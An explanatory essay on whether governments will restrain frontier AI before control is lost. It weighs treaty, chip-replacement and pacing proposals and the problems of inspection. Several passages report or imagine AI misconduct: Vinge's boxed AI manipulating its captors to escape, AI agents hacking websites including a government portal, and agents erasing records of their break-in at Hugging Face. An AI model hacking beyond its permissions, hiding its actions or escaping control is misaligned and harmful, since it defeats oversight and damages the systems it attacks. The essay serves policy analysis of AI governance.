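# Whether governments would restrain advanced AI before it is too late

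## The argument that governments will not act in time

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some researchers fear that people will lose control of more capable future models, and many who share this fear look to governments to restrain the companies. Pessimists argue that governments will not act in time. They reason that preventing the danger would require intrusive worldwide controls, that states accept such controls only when they are badly frightened, and that nothing will frighten them enough in the few years that remain.

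AI developers began to call for restraint in the autumn of 2026, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation to that end, and a few hours later OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. On 19 November, President Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would let nobody "control and stifle" the technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). China's foreign ministry had responded to the September appeal by warning against fear-mongering, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt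 process of global AI governance* (2026).

### What governments would restrain

Developers train a frontier model rather than writing it line by line. Software adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model predicts its data well, and later rounds of training shape its behaviour. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Governments are interested in it because calculation on this scale needs chips and buildings, which inspectors can visit. An essay in Just Security, a journal of law and security policy, draws a comparison with research on hazardous biological, chemical and nuclear substances, where authorities license researchers and require containment.

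Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The word has become confusing because Trump uses it, or the initials SI, for AI in general. Hindustan Times' *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports that he does so because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. So when he says that the United States leads the world in superintelligence, he means today's products. OpenAI uses the word in the older sense, for AI that has not yet been built.

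The route to advanced AI that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the reasoning in the 1960s, in a passage that the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work can design a better machine, which can do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

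Vinge doubted that people could keep control of an advanced AI, in the sense of being able to correct or stop it if it acted against their interests, even if they locked it up. In his thought experiment, you are confined to your house with only a narrow data link to the outside, and your captors think a million times more slowly than you do, so a year of your thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years of your own time, you would surely find "helpful advice" to give them that happened to set you free. He also did not expect built-in rules to help much. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would then favour the rivals.

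Present systems do not think like Vinge's prisoner, but the companies that build them report related problems. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably pursues what its developers intend). In 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, also hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

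Most AI law governs use, such as what a hospital or a carmaker may do with a finished system. The Just Security essay judged such rules, for autonomous vehicles, medical devices or financial technology, the most likely to gain traction. For anyone who fears loss of control, they start too late, because a dangerous model could act against its makers inside the company before it has any customers. Restraining development means that a government can forbid a company to train a model at all, or to run it internally. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's proposed law would give regulators this power. A state also gives up more by forbidding development than by forbidding one use, because it goes without the technology and may one day face it in the hands of someone else.

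### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Preventing the danger requires intrusive controls, meaning rules on AI development backed by inspection and enforcement, inside every state able to build dangerous AI.
2. States accept such controls only when badly frightened.
3. They are not that frightened, and will not become so in time.
4. The time left is a few years.

The conclusion is that governments will not prevent the danger. This does not make disaster certain, since developers might solve the technical problem without government help, or the world might be lucky. Even this limited conclusion requires all four premises.

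The word "every" matters in premise 1 because without it the United States could deal with the danger by regulating a few companies at home, and the rest of the world would not need to be frightened into acting. Amodei leans toward this view. He holds that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. But according to Diario TI, he also thinks a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, so he wants laws instead of voluntary promises. The same reasoning applied to countries supports premise 1, because careful American firms cannot make up for a careless project in a country that American law does not reach.

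If premise 2 were false, governments might let inspectors in for ordinary reasons, such as a share in the benefits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, is a partial precedent. It rests on a bargain in which states receive help with peaceful nuclear technology and promise not to make weapons with it. But as the Just Security essay points out, diplomats negotiated that bargain while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, so it is unclear from this case whether the reward would have been enough without the fear. The essay, written when the European Union's AI law was still a draft, also noted that no major jurisdiction had banned research into general AI. It suggested two explanations: the threat did not seem immediate, and a ban might merely push the research elsewhere. Both are consistent with premise 2, though the second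 also involves a fear, that of losing an industry.

Premises 3 and 4 have to be assessed together, because whether governments act in time depends on how much time they have. Governments that are calm today could still grow alarmed, negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors if they had thirty years. With three or four years, they would have to become alarmed almost at once. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged in September that major AI safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents occur. If that is right, whether governments act in time depends largely on whether such an incident comes early enough for them to respond.

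*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives another reason to expect calm. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want superintelligence stopped, describe policymakers and companies as each misplacing their trust in the other. Policymakers in Washington tell them that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the companies tell them that regulation will fix the problem. An adviser they know reported in June 2025 that Congress mostly did not believe the companies when they said outright that they were working on superintelligence. This evidence is anecdotal and ageing. Half of the misplaced trust has since broken down, now that the heads of two leading companies say publicly that they should not be left to manage alone, but it is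 less clear that the other half has.

### Whether fear would be enough

The natural, hopeful reply is that as AI becomes more dangerous, the danger will become more visible, people will become frightened, and governments will act. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute a version of this argument to Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but thought humanity would be more likely to rally against it as it rose.

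If he is right about the fright, premise 3 is false and the pessimistic argument fails as it stands. The hopeful conclusion still does not follow, because premise 2 makes fear necessary for controls but leaves open whether it is sufficient. A frightened government can join its rivals in holding the technology back, or it can try to build it before they do. The hopeful reply therefore also needs the premise that fear leads to restraint rather than racing. Whether it does depends largely on what governments fear. Fear of the technology itself gives them a reason to cooperate with other states that share that fear, while fear of a rival who owns it gives them a reason to hurry. Washington already takes forceful action on AI out of fear of a rival. In November, the same week that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against regulation, it moved to require licences before data centres in Singapore, Malaysia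 and three other countries could give Chinese customers the use of advanced American chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

Vinge argued in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He used the term for the point at which intelligence greater than human begins to drive progress and old models of the world stop working. He thought progress would continue even if all governments understood the threat and were "in deadly fear of it". In his view, every advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so compelling that laws or customs against it only ensure that someone else gets there first.

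People sometimes cite this as an early form of the argument in four premises. It is a different claim, and a more radical one. On the four-premise view fear could save the situation and there will be too little of it. On Vinge's view there could be any amount of it and it would not help. A little arithmetic brings out the difference. Let $f$ be the chance that governments become frightened enough in time, $r$ the chance that frightened governments then restrain AI together instead of racing, and $w$ the chance that their controls work. If premise 1 is true, the chance that governments prevent the danger is

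$$f \times r \times w.$$

If, for illustration, $f = 0.6$, $r = 0.5$ and $w = 0.5$, the product is 0.15. An optimist who is nearly sure that fear will come might raise $f$ to 0.9, but this increases the product only to 0.225. The four-premise argument implies that $f$ is close to zero. Vinge thinks $r$ is close to zero, so the size of $f$ hardly matters. No survey of how worried politicians are can therefore refute him. Only a case in which frightened rivals jointly gave up something of great competitive value would count against him.

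Vinge's claim that a ban lets someone else get the technology first is plainly true of a ban in one country, but not obviously true of one that binds every capable state and that inspectors can check. He mentions laws and customs but does not discuss inspectors. Not everyone accepts that the competitive pressure is inevitable, either. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that technologies develop towards money and that regulation changes where the money is. That is a reasonable answer for companies under one government, but there is no regulator to change the incentives between governments unless states create one. Vinge himself was not a complete fatalist, since he thought people could still choose the initial conditions.

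Twenty years later the essayist Brian Tomasik wrote directly about relations between states in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013), which he revised until 2016. He expected governments to take over AI development sooner or later, because no serious military would leave such a technology in private hands. He allowed for three exceptions, which were a breakthrough too sudden to react to, a project that stayed hidden, and developers who fled to a safe haven. None of these describes 2026, when companies announce their aims in public and still keep their projects, so his prediction has not come true so far. His main concern was that hostile states racing each other would be more willing to skimp on safety and more inclined to treat AI as a weapon.

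Tomasik collected some discouraging assessments of the prospects for agreement. The arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technological change that the United States both wanted and was able to pursue while the agreement lasted. A year later Greenwood allowed that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles was more significant, but he thought it had blocked one application of a known technology, not the development of a new one. This is again the distinction between restricting use and restricting development, and holding back frontier AI would require restricting development. The legal scholar John McGinnis filled a gap in Vinge's argument by arguing that international institutions cannot verify whether each party is keeping a ban on AI weapons. As counterexamples, Tomasik cited the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding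 lasers, which he considered successes. He saw the best hope in a single world government, which would have no rivals to race against, but he warned against relying on it.

The most telling evidence in the essay is a report by the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American military would try to prevent the creation of AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, since prevention would only raise the chance that a foreign power created AI first. The group had accepted the danger, at least for the length of the discussion, and it led them to favor racing. A conversation at one academy is thin evidence about what a government would do, but it bears directly on the premise that the hopeful reply needs.

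A friend of Tomasik's suggested that talking about AI arms races might start one. Tomasik thought the risk small, partly because governments that consider the matter decades before the technology is feasible are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic. They can see that negotiations have time to work before anyone loses much ground. If he is right, fear favours restraint when it comes early and racing when it comes late. Anyone who believes premise 4 must then conclude that the decades in which alarm would have done the most good are largely over.

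### Where people stand

Four positions account for most of the debate in late 2026. Some people want states to prohibit superintelligence by treaty. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw it in the United States. Others, including Amodei, want development to continue under law at a pace that safety work can match. A third group wants its own country to win the race first. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Trump as saying that whoever wins with AI wins. A fourth group denies that the danger is real or near.

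These positions respond to different premises of the argument. Prohibitionists accept that only intrusive controls would work, and campaign to make premise 3 false. They consider pacing too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object that neither scientists nor regulators know how to tell reliably what dangers a given model will pose, so case-by-case approval could certify reckless work as safe. Supporters of pacing hope that measures weaker than premise 1 requires will be enough. Amodei calls a pause both "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, his only objection is that states will not cooperate, and his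 view is closer to the pessimists' than it sounds. Those who want to win the race must assume that the winner can control what it builds. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody can win such a race while the technical problem remains unsolved.

### The case that the danger is unreal or remote

People who deny the danger may think it is unreal or just remote, and these two claims undermine different parts of the argument. If the danger is unreal, governments have nothing to prevent and are right to be calm. If it is real but remote, premise 4 is false, and slow institutions may still act in time.

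The oldest reason for thinking the danger unreal is the claim that machines cannot think. Vinge took this possibility seriously and cited two critics. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer running a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Searle's point, even if correct, is little reason to dismiss the danger, because a program that understands nothing can still break into a computer. Penrose's would matter more, since it sets a limit on what machines can achieve, but it looks weaker in practice than it did. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof holds up, any such limit lies well beyond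 most of what human mathematicians do.

Hardware was another reason for doubt. Some participants at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, the machines of the day were as much as ten billion times less powerful than a brain. Vinge wrote that if they were right, engineers would have very powerful machines that never "woke up", and there would be no runaway. In that scenario, performance would level off in the early 2000s, but computing power kept growing.

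Believers in thinking machines also have a poor record of predicting when they will arrive. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. By 1993 the writer Charles Platt had remarked that enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge responded that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. The earlier misses are a good reason to distrust any exact year, including the one in premise 4, but they do not show whether the next forecast will be too early or too late.

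Some sceptics in China make a more practical argument, accepting that AI has some dangers but denying that these call for slowing the whole field. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes a forum in Hong Kong where Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that AI is an engineering system built by people and not an uncontrollable force of nature. He pointed out that civil aviation combines strict safety rules with steady innovation. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. The session's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, raised a weakness in this position, cautioning that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. The comparison with aviation is imperfect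 for this reason, since aircraft engineers usually know what load will break a wing.

Some people distrust the warnings because of who gives them. Trump and his allies call them overblown or self-serving, Garekar writes, and Gong spoke of powerful figures with vested interests. The suspicion has some basis. Karpf, who favours regulation, notes that Amodei asked for a slower race while his own company, Anthropic, was winning it, and large firms can hope that favourable rules will raise costs for their competitors. Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same conduct. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that the only federal bill Anthropic has supported would have done none of what Amodei's essay recommends, and he concludes that the company wants less oversight than its chief executive says it does. Both readings are reasons to give less weight to what the companies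 say, but they do not bear on whether a superintelligent machine would be controllable, a question that Good and Vinge raised when they had no AI company to promote.

Sceptics can fairly say that nobody has yet seen the catastrophe that others fear. The Just Security essay, which supports an international agency for AI, concedes that there is no evidence of AI's destructive power as visceral as Hiroshima, that the fears may be overblown, and that AI might help solve the problems it creates. The hacking incidents of 2026 have weakened the first concession somewhat by showing that AI agents can do harm their developers did not intend, but they are not evidence of an AI system that people were unable to stop.

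## What intrusive global controls would involve

Controls on AI are more intrusive the more a state must give up to the outsiders who check and enforce them. A state may have to give up the secrecy of its computing sites, accept limits on the models its companies train and the research its scientists pursue and publish, and face punishment when others believe it has cheated. Premise 1 is that nothing milder would prevent the danger. Published proposals differ widely in how much they would require states to give up.

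The most demanding of the four proposals is a draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed hard caps on the computing power anyone may use to train or run an AI system, and strict liability for the makers of the most dangerous systems. In October 2026 a group of academics proposed replacing the chips that can train models with chips that can only run them. Amodei's five principles, from the essay of 30 November, are the mildest, since they would regulate companies under national law.

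| Proposal | Secrecy of computing sites | Freedom to train | Freedom of research | Immunity from enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Register of chips, foreign inspectors on site | Ban above a fixed amount of computing | Ban on work that makes general AI more capable or cheaper | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |
| Chip replacement | Register of existing chips, checks on their use | No new frontier models for about ten years | Controls fall on hardware | Pressure through the supply of chips |
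| Aguirre | Accounts of computing used | Hard caps, also on running models | Safety guarantees before the riskiest work | National liability law first, treaties later |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | Regulators can block a model or delay its use in research | No general limit | National law |

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues would limit training compute. They would prefer to limit models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their agreement bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. For runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the developer must first submit its code and data for review, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. Post-training, or further training of an existing model, has a separate ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP for models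 that predate the agreement.

These limits are below the frontier of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the ceiling, and between 50 and 100 existing models were over it by the middle of 2025. People could keep using those models but not build successors to them. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what states already had and obliged the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. They describe their figures as guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

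A ceiling on training is worth little unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft measures chips against the H100, a processor made by the American company Nvidia. Any linked group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the government has declared. The choice of 16 follows from the training limits. In practice an H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so 16 of them need

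$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or two years, to reach the banned level. They reach $10^{22}$ in about a week. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do modest work but would find a forbidden run impractical.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and list them in a register, with the location, type and quantity of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into larger sites and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones.

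Inside the declared sites, the methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on power and network traffic. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off. Inspectors can also carry out challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, up to 20 a year in any one country, and the host has 24 hours to let them in.

Under the draft, the governing council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, which makes inspections less intrusive for the two leading AI powers than for everyone else. After a veto, the other country would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which the draft forbids anyone to obstruct, and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum.

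The limits on research exist because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train would take about $1.2 \times 10^{22}$, or nine days on 16 H100s, which no inspector could police. The draft therefore bans or supervises research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members may not fund, teach or publish the banned part. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

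To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where former AI scientists work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. Nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government dropped a case that might have settled this.

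A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state surrender hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facilities, and the other members promise not to retaliate. This also applies to countries that never signed. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission means to build a superintelligence, so nobody has to prove that intent.

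Scher and colleagues acknowledge that countries would forgo useful AI under these controls and that the United States would give up its technological lead. They also warn that verification could leak sensitive information, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse on this last risk, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

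Scher and colleagues also list political obstacles. Neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, and neither trusts the other. Armies and intelligence agencies may not want foreigners near their computers, but giving them special treatment may look unfair to everyone else. China would not accept Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, as a state party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. They have no comparable solution for the lack of political will. They propose starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages.

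### Replacing the chips

The draft would allow chips that can train models and require monitoring of their use, while the plan of October 2026 would gradually eliminate those chips. More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions signed the working paper that sets out the plan, and two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it to the magazine Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train new models and would make "inference-only" chips instead. These would efficiently run finished models, as happens when someone asks ChatGPT a question, but would restrict the operations that training needs, for a pause of about ten years.

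A hardware limit on training would block the most feared form of recursive self-improvement, since a model trying to train its own successor would face the same limit as a human engineer. Manufacturers could also set chips to run only models that had passed safety standards.

Fithian thinks controls could be enforced because the industry depends on so few companies. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the mirrors inside them. China has tried hard to build its own supply chain but still needs foreign components. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips without inspecting data centres. Existing chips are harder to control, because governments would have to find and register most of them and verify that nobody trains AI on them until replacements arrive. Fithian expects purchase and tax records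 to reveal where they are, because a business that buys $10 million of equipment wants the tax deduction.

He also argues that cheating would have to be enormous to matter. OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres a tenth of that size, but doubt they could find those with around 1,000 chips. These estimates are fairly consistent, but a ten-year pause gives a cheat a lot of time. If 100,000 chips take five months, then 10,000 of the same chips take 50 months, so a state that hid one site with 10,000 chips could repeat the Astra run in a little over four years. It would only have caught up with the frontier of 2026, unless its researchers had meanwhile found more efficient methods.

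The pause would do much less about models that already exist. People could still misuse them, and agents like those that broke into websites in 2026 could keep doing so. Existing models can also do AI research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that models did not obviously seem capable of advancing the field much by themselves, which made it reasonable to concentrate on training. That judgement looks weaker now that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Aguirre's cap on the computing used to run AI would partly close this gap by limiting how fast a system can operate, but it would also limit harmless uses.

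Holliday and Fithian studied only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has paused. Others could slow down a superpower that refused, but Fithian says imposing a pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei would let development continue under five rules. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Companies would have to wait before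 using a new model to help build its successor. The fifth rule, as Common Dreams summarises it, would require companies to meet set safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period is the most novel part. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants it to last 60 to 90 days, and that a qualified agency could extend it. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, which exempts safety research.

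A simple model shows what the wait would do. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an AI system takes six months to build a successor, the successor takes three months to build the next, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months},$$

so within a year the process would run through as many generations as physics allows. A compulsory wait of 90 days between generations limits it to about four a year, and a wait of 60 days to about six. This rules out a runaway that happens too fast for anyone to notice. But it does nothing to limit how much more capable each generation is than the last, and older models could keep working on research while the newest one waits.

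Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety organisation, calls the waiting periods "too fast" and says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically, according to Common Dreams. The rule would help most if evaluators could find out in two or three months whether a model is safe. If they cannot, as Westover and Sheffield maintain, the wait only postpones the risk.

The rules would also apply only to companies that American law can reach. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most. If Chinese developers did not wait and were otherwise equally fast, two to six such waits would use up the lead. His September essay therefore called for coordinating with China on safety and keeping the export controls that deny it advanced chips. These aims are in some tension, because Beijing would have to cooperate with a country that is deliberately holding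 it back.

Other critics think the plan gives the state or the companies too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never about the officials who could shut it down. He also fears regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency meant to oversee it. A columnist in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that the outside auditors would come from a network that Anthropic and its associates fund. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, attacked an earlier plan for federal testing as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that models would wait in line while China won.

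Some evidence supports the worry about capture. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Politico report on the federal bill that Bullock criticised, which Anthropic circulated in October. According to the report, the bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under that test, an agency could rarely have blocked a model whose dangers were uncertain, as they usually are with a new model.

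### Why states refuse to be inspected

Both plans that would stop frontier training depend on the United States and China being able to check on each other. States have often refused such checks even when a deal would have left both sides better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because an agreement needs monitoring good enough to catch cheating, but a rival could use the same monitoring to learn where and how to attack. If inspections strict enough to satisfy one side leave the other too exposed, the two will not reach an agreement, even if both want to stop racing.

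A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a treaty is worth 10 units to a state, a surprise attack on its data centres would do it 1,000 units of harm, and strict inspection raises the chance of a successful attack by two percentage points. The expected loss is $0.02 \times 1{,}000 = 20$, so the state rejects a treaty it would have kept. Looser inspection might raise the chance by only half a point, for an expected loss of 5, which the state would accept. But its rival may then reject the treaty, concluding that it could not detect cheating.

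The example also suggests why premise 2 links controls to fear. If the government came to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, the treaty might be worth 100 to it, and it would accept strict inspection. Better inspection technology could also make strict inspection acceptable, without any extra fear, by reducing the exposure.

The draft agreement would leave data centres highly exposed, partly on purpose. It would give rivals a register of every significant cluster, concentrate the chips in fewer places, and possibly require that inspectors be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that members could disable concentrated chips more easily, and they also mention chips that the council could switch off remotely. These measures make enforcement credible, but a government that doubts its rival's intentions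 would see the register as a list of targets.

Recent history would not reassure such a government. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iran, where international inspectors had worked for years. Scher and colleagues cite both cases as precedents for enforcement, but a state deciding whether to admit inspectors could just as easily see them as reasons to refuse.

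Data centres are less sensitive than missile silos in one respect, because the largest are hard to hide and companies often announce them. A foreign air force would therefore learn little about them from a register. It would learn more about small and military sites, and inspections could reveal how a site is powered, cooled and defended. The draft lets governments admit fewer foreigners to sensitive facilities and rely more on automatic equipment there, but these are also the places where a rival would most suspect a secret project.

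Model weights, the numerical settings inside a model, raise a different problem, because anyone who copies them has the model. A nuclear inspector cannot carry off a warhead, but a dishonest AI inspector might leave with a copy of a model, which is nearly as valuable. Under the draft, inspectors would read code and data on site, their access would be logged, and they could not remove storage devices. The draft also promises that no member will gain access to a model it did not train without the owner's consent. Yet the technical body that runs the system can demand copies of models during and after training, and it must pass everything it receives to the United States and China. Negotiators would have to decide which of these clauses prevails. American companies have the most to lose if this is left unclear, because they are ahead.

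### What inspectors can check without learning secrets

Cold War negotiators faced a similar difficulty and sometimes solved it by keeping inspectors outside. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. The IAEA does much of its work with equipment its staff leave behind, including about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

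Inspectors could watch a data centre from outside in much the same way, since power use, heat and network traffic all give clues about what the machines are doing. Requiring slow cables between chips is even more promising. Training on many chips at once requires them to exchange far more data than inference does, at least with the methods of 2025, so an operator with slow cables can run models but can hardly train one. An inspector can check the cables without reading any code, and can also confirm that machines are off without learning what they used to do. Scher and colleagues warn that such outside measurements are unlikely to be enough by themselves.

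Inspectors need more access to confirm what a chip has computed. The operator can declare its workloads, and inspectors can rerun some of them to check that the results match. This works only if someone the operator trusts handles the code and data. Tamper-resistant features on the chip could report the type of work without revealing its content, but current versions have security holes, and Scher and colleagues expect secure ones to take years. Until then, they want people on site or the chips turned off.

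The chip-replacement plan reduces this difficulty by moving much of the checking to the factory. Once inference-only chips have replaced the others, inspectors need to know what a chip can do rather than how its owner uses it. They would still have to examine designs closely, because a chip's appearance reveals little about its functions, but there are only a few advanced factories, and they hold no model weights.

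Some things seem impossible to check without seeing secrets. An inspector has to read the code to tell whether a permitted training run uses a forbidden new method. Someone has to read users' questions and a finished model's answers to tell whether it is doing AI research. A few scientists with a new idea and ordinary computers leave almost nothing to measure, so the draft resorts to interviews and informers. The most intrusive parts of the draft mostly address such cases.

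### How much intrusion the danger requires

Premise 1 is therefore too simple, because how intrusive the controls must be depends on how much computing it takes to build something dangerous. As long as it takes 100,000 chips running for months, governments can leave scientists alone and concentrate on chip factories and a few very large sites. They would still have to let others confirm what those sites are doing, which is already a serious concession for the United States and China. If a few hundred chips become enough, governments would need something close to the full draft, including its limits on research, and even that might fail.

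Amodei's principles would make premise 1 false only if careful developers could keep control of what they build and countries outside the rules either stayed behind or adopted similar rules. He believes the first condition holds and hopes to secure the second through export controls and diplomacy. Those who think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reject the first condition, so they would consider even a well-regulated race dangerous.

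Stopping frontier training would therefore require less intrusive controls than the pessimistic argument assumes. The United States and China would have to open their largest computing sites to some form of checking, and governments would have to control the supply of chips. They would not need a worldwide ban on publishing research or advance permission to bomb violators, at least while training remains so expensive. This weakens the rest of the pessimistic argument, because governments would not have to be as frightened to accept meters and slower cables as they would to let a rival interview their scientists.

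## What "too late" means and how much time is left

According to Premise 4, governments have a few years to act. Testing that premise requires specifying what becomes impossible afterward. A point of no return is the time after which a form of control can no longer prevent the danger it was designed for. Different forms of control have different points of no return, so it can be too late for one while others still work.

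### Four points of no return

The most final point at which it is "too late" comes when an AI system escapes human control, because laws, inspections and limits on chips are then useless against it. People might not notice the escape at once. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, they tried to erase the records of what they had done, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

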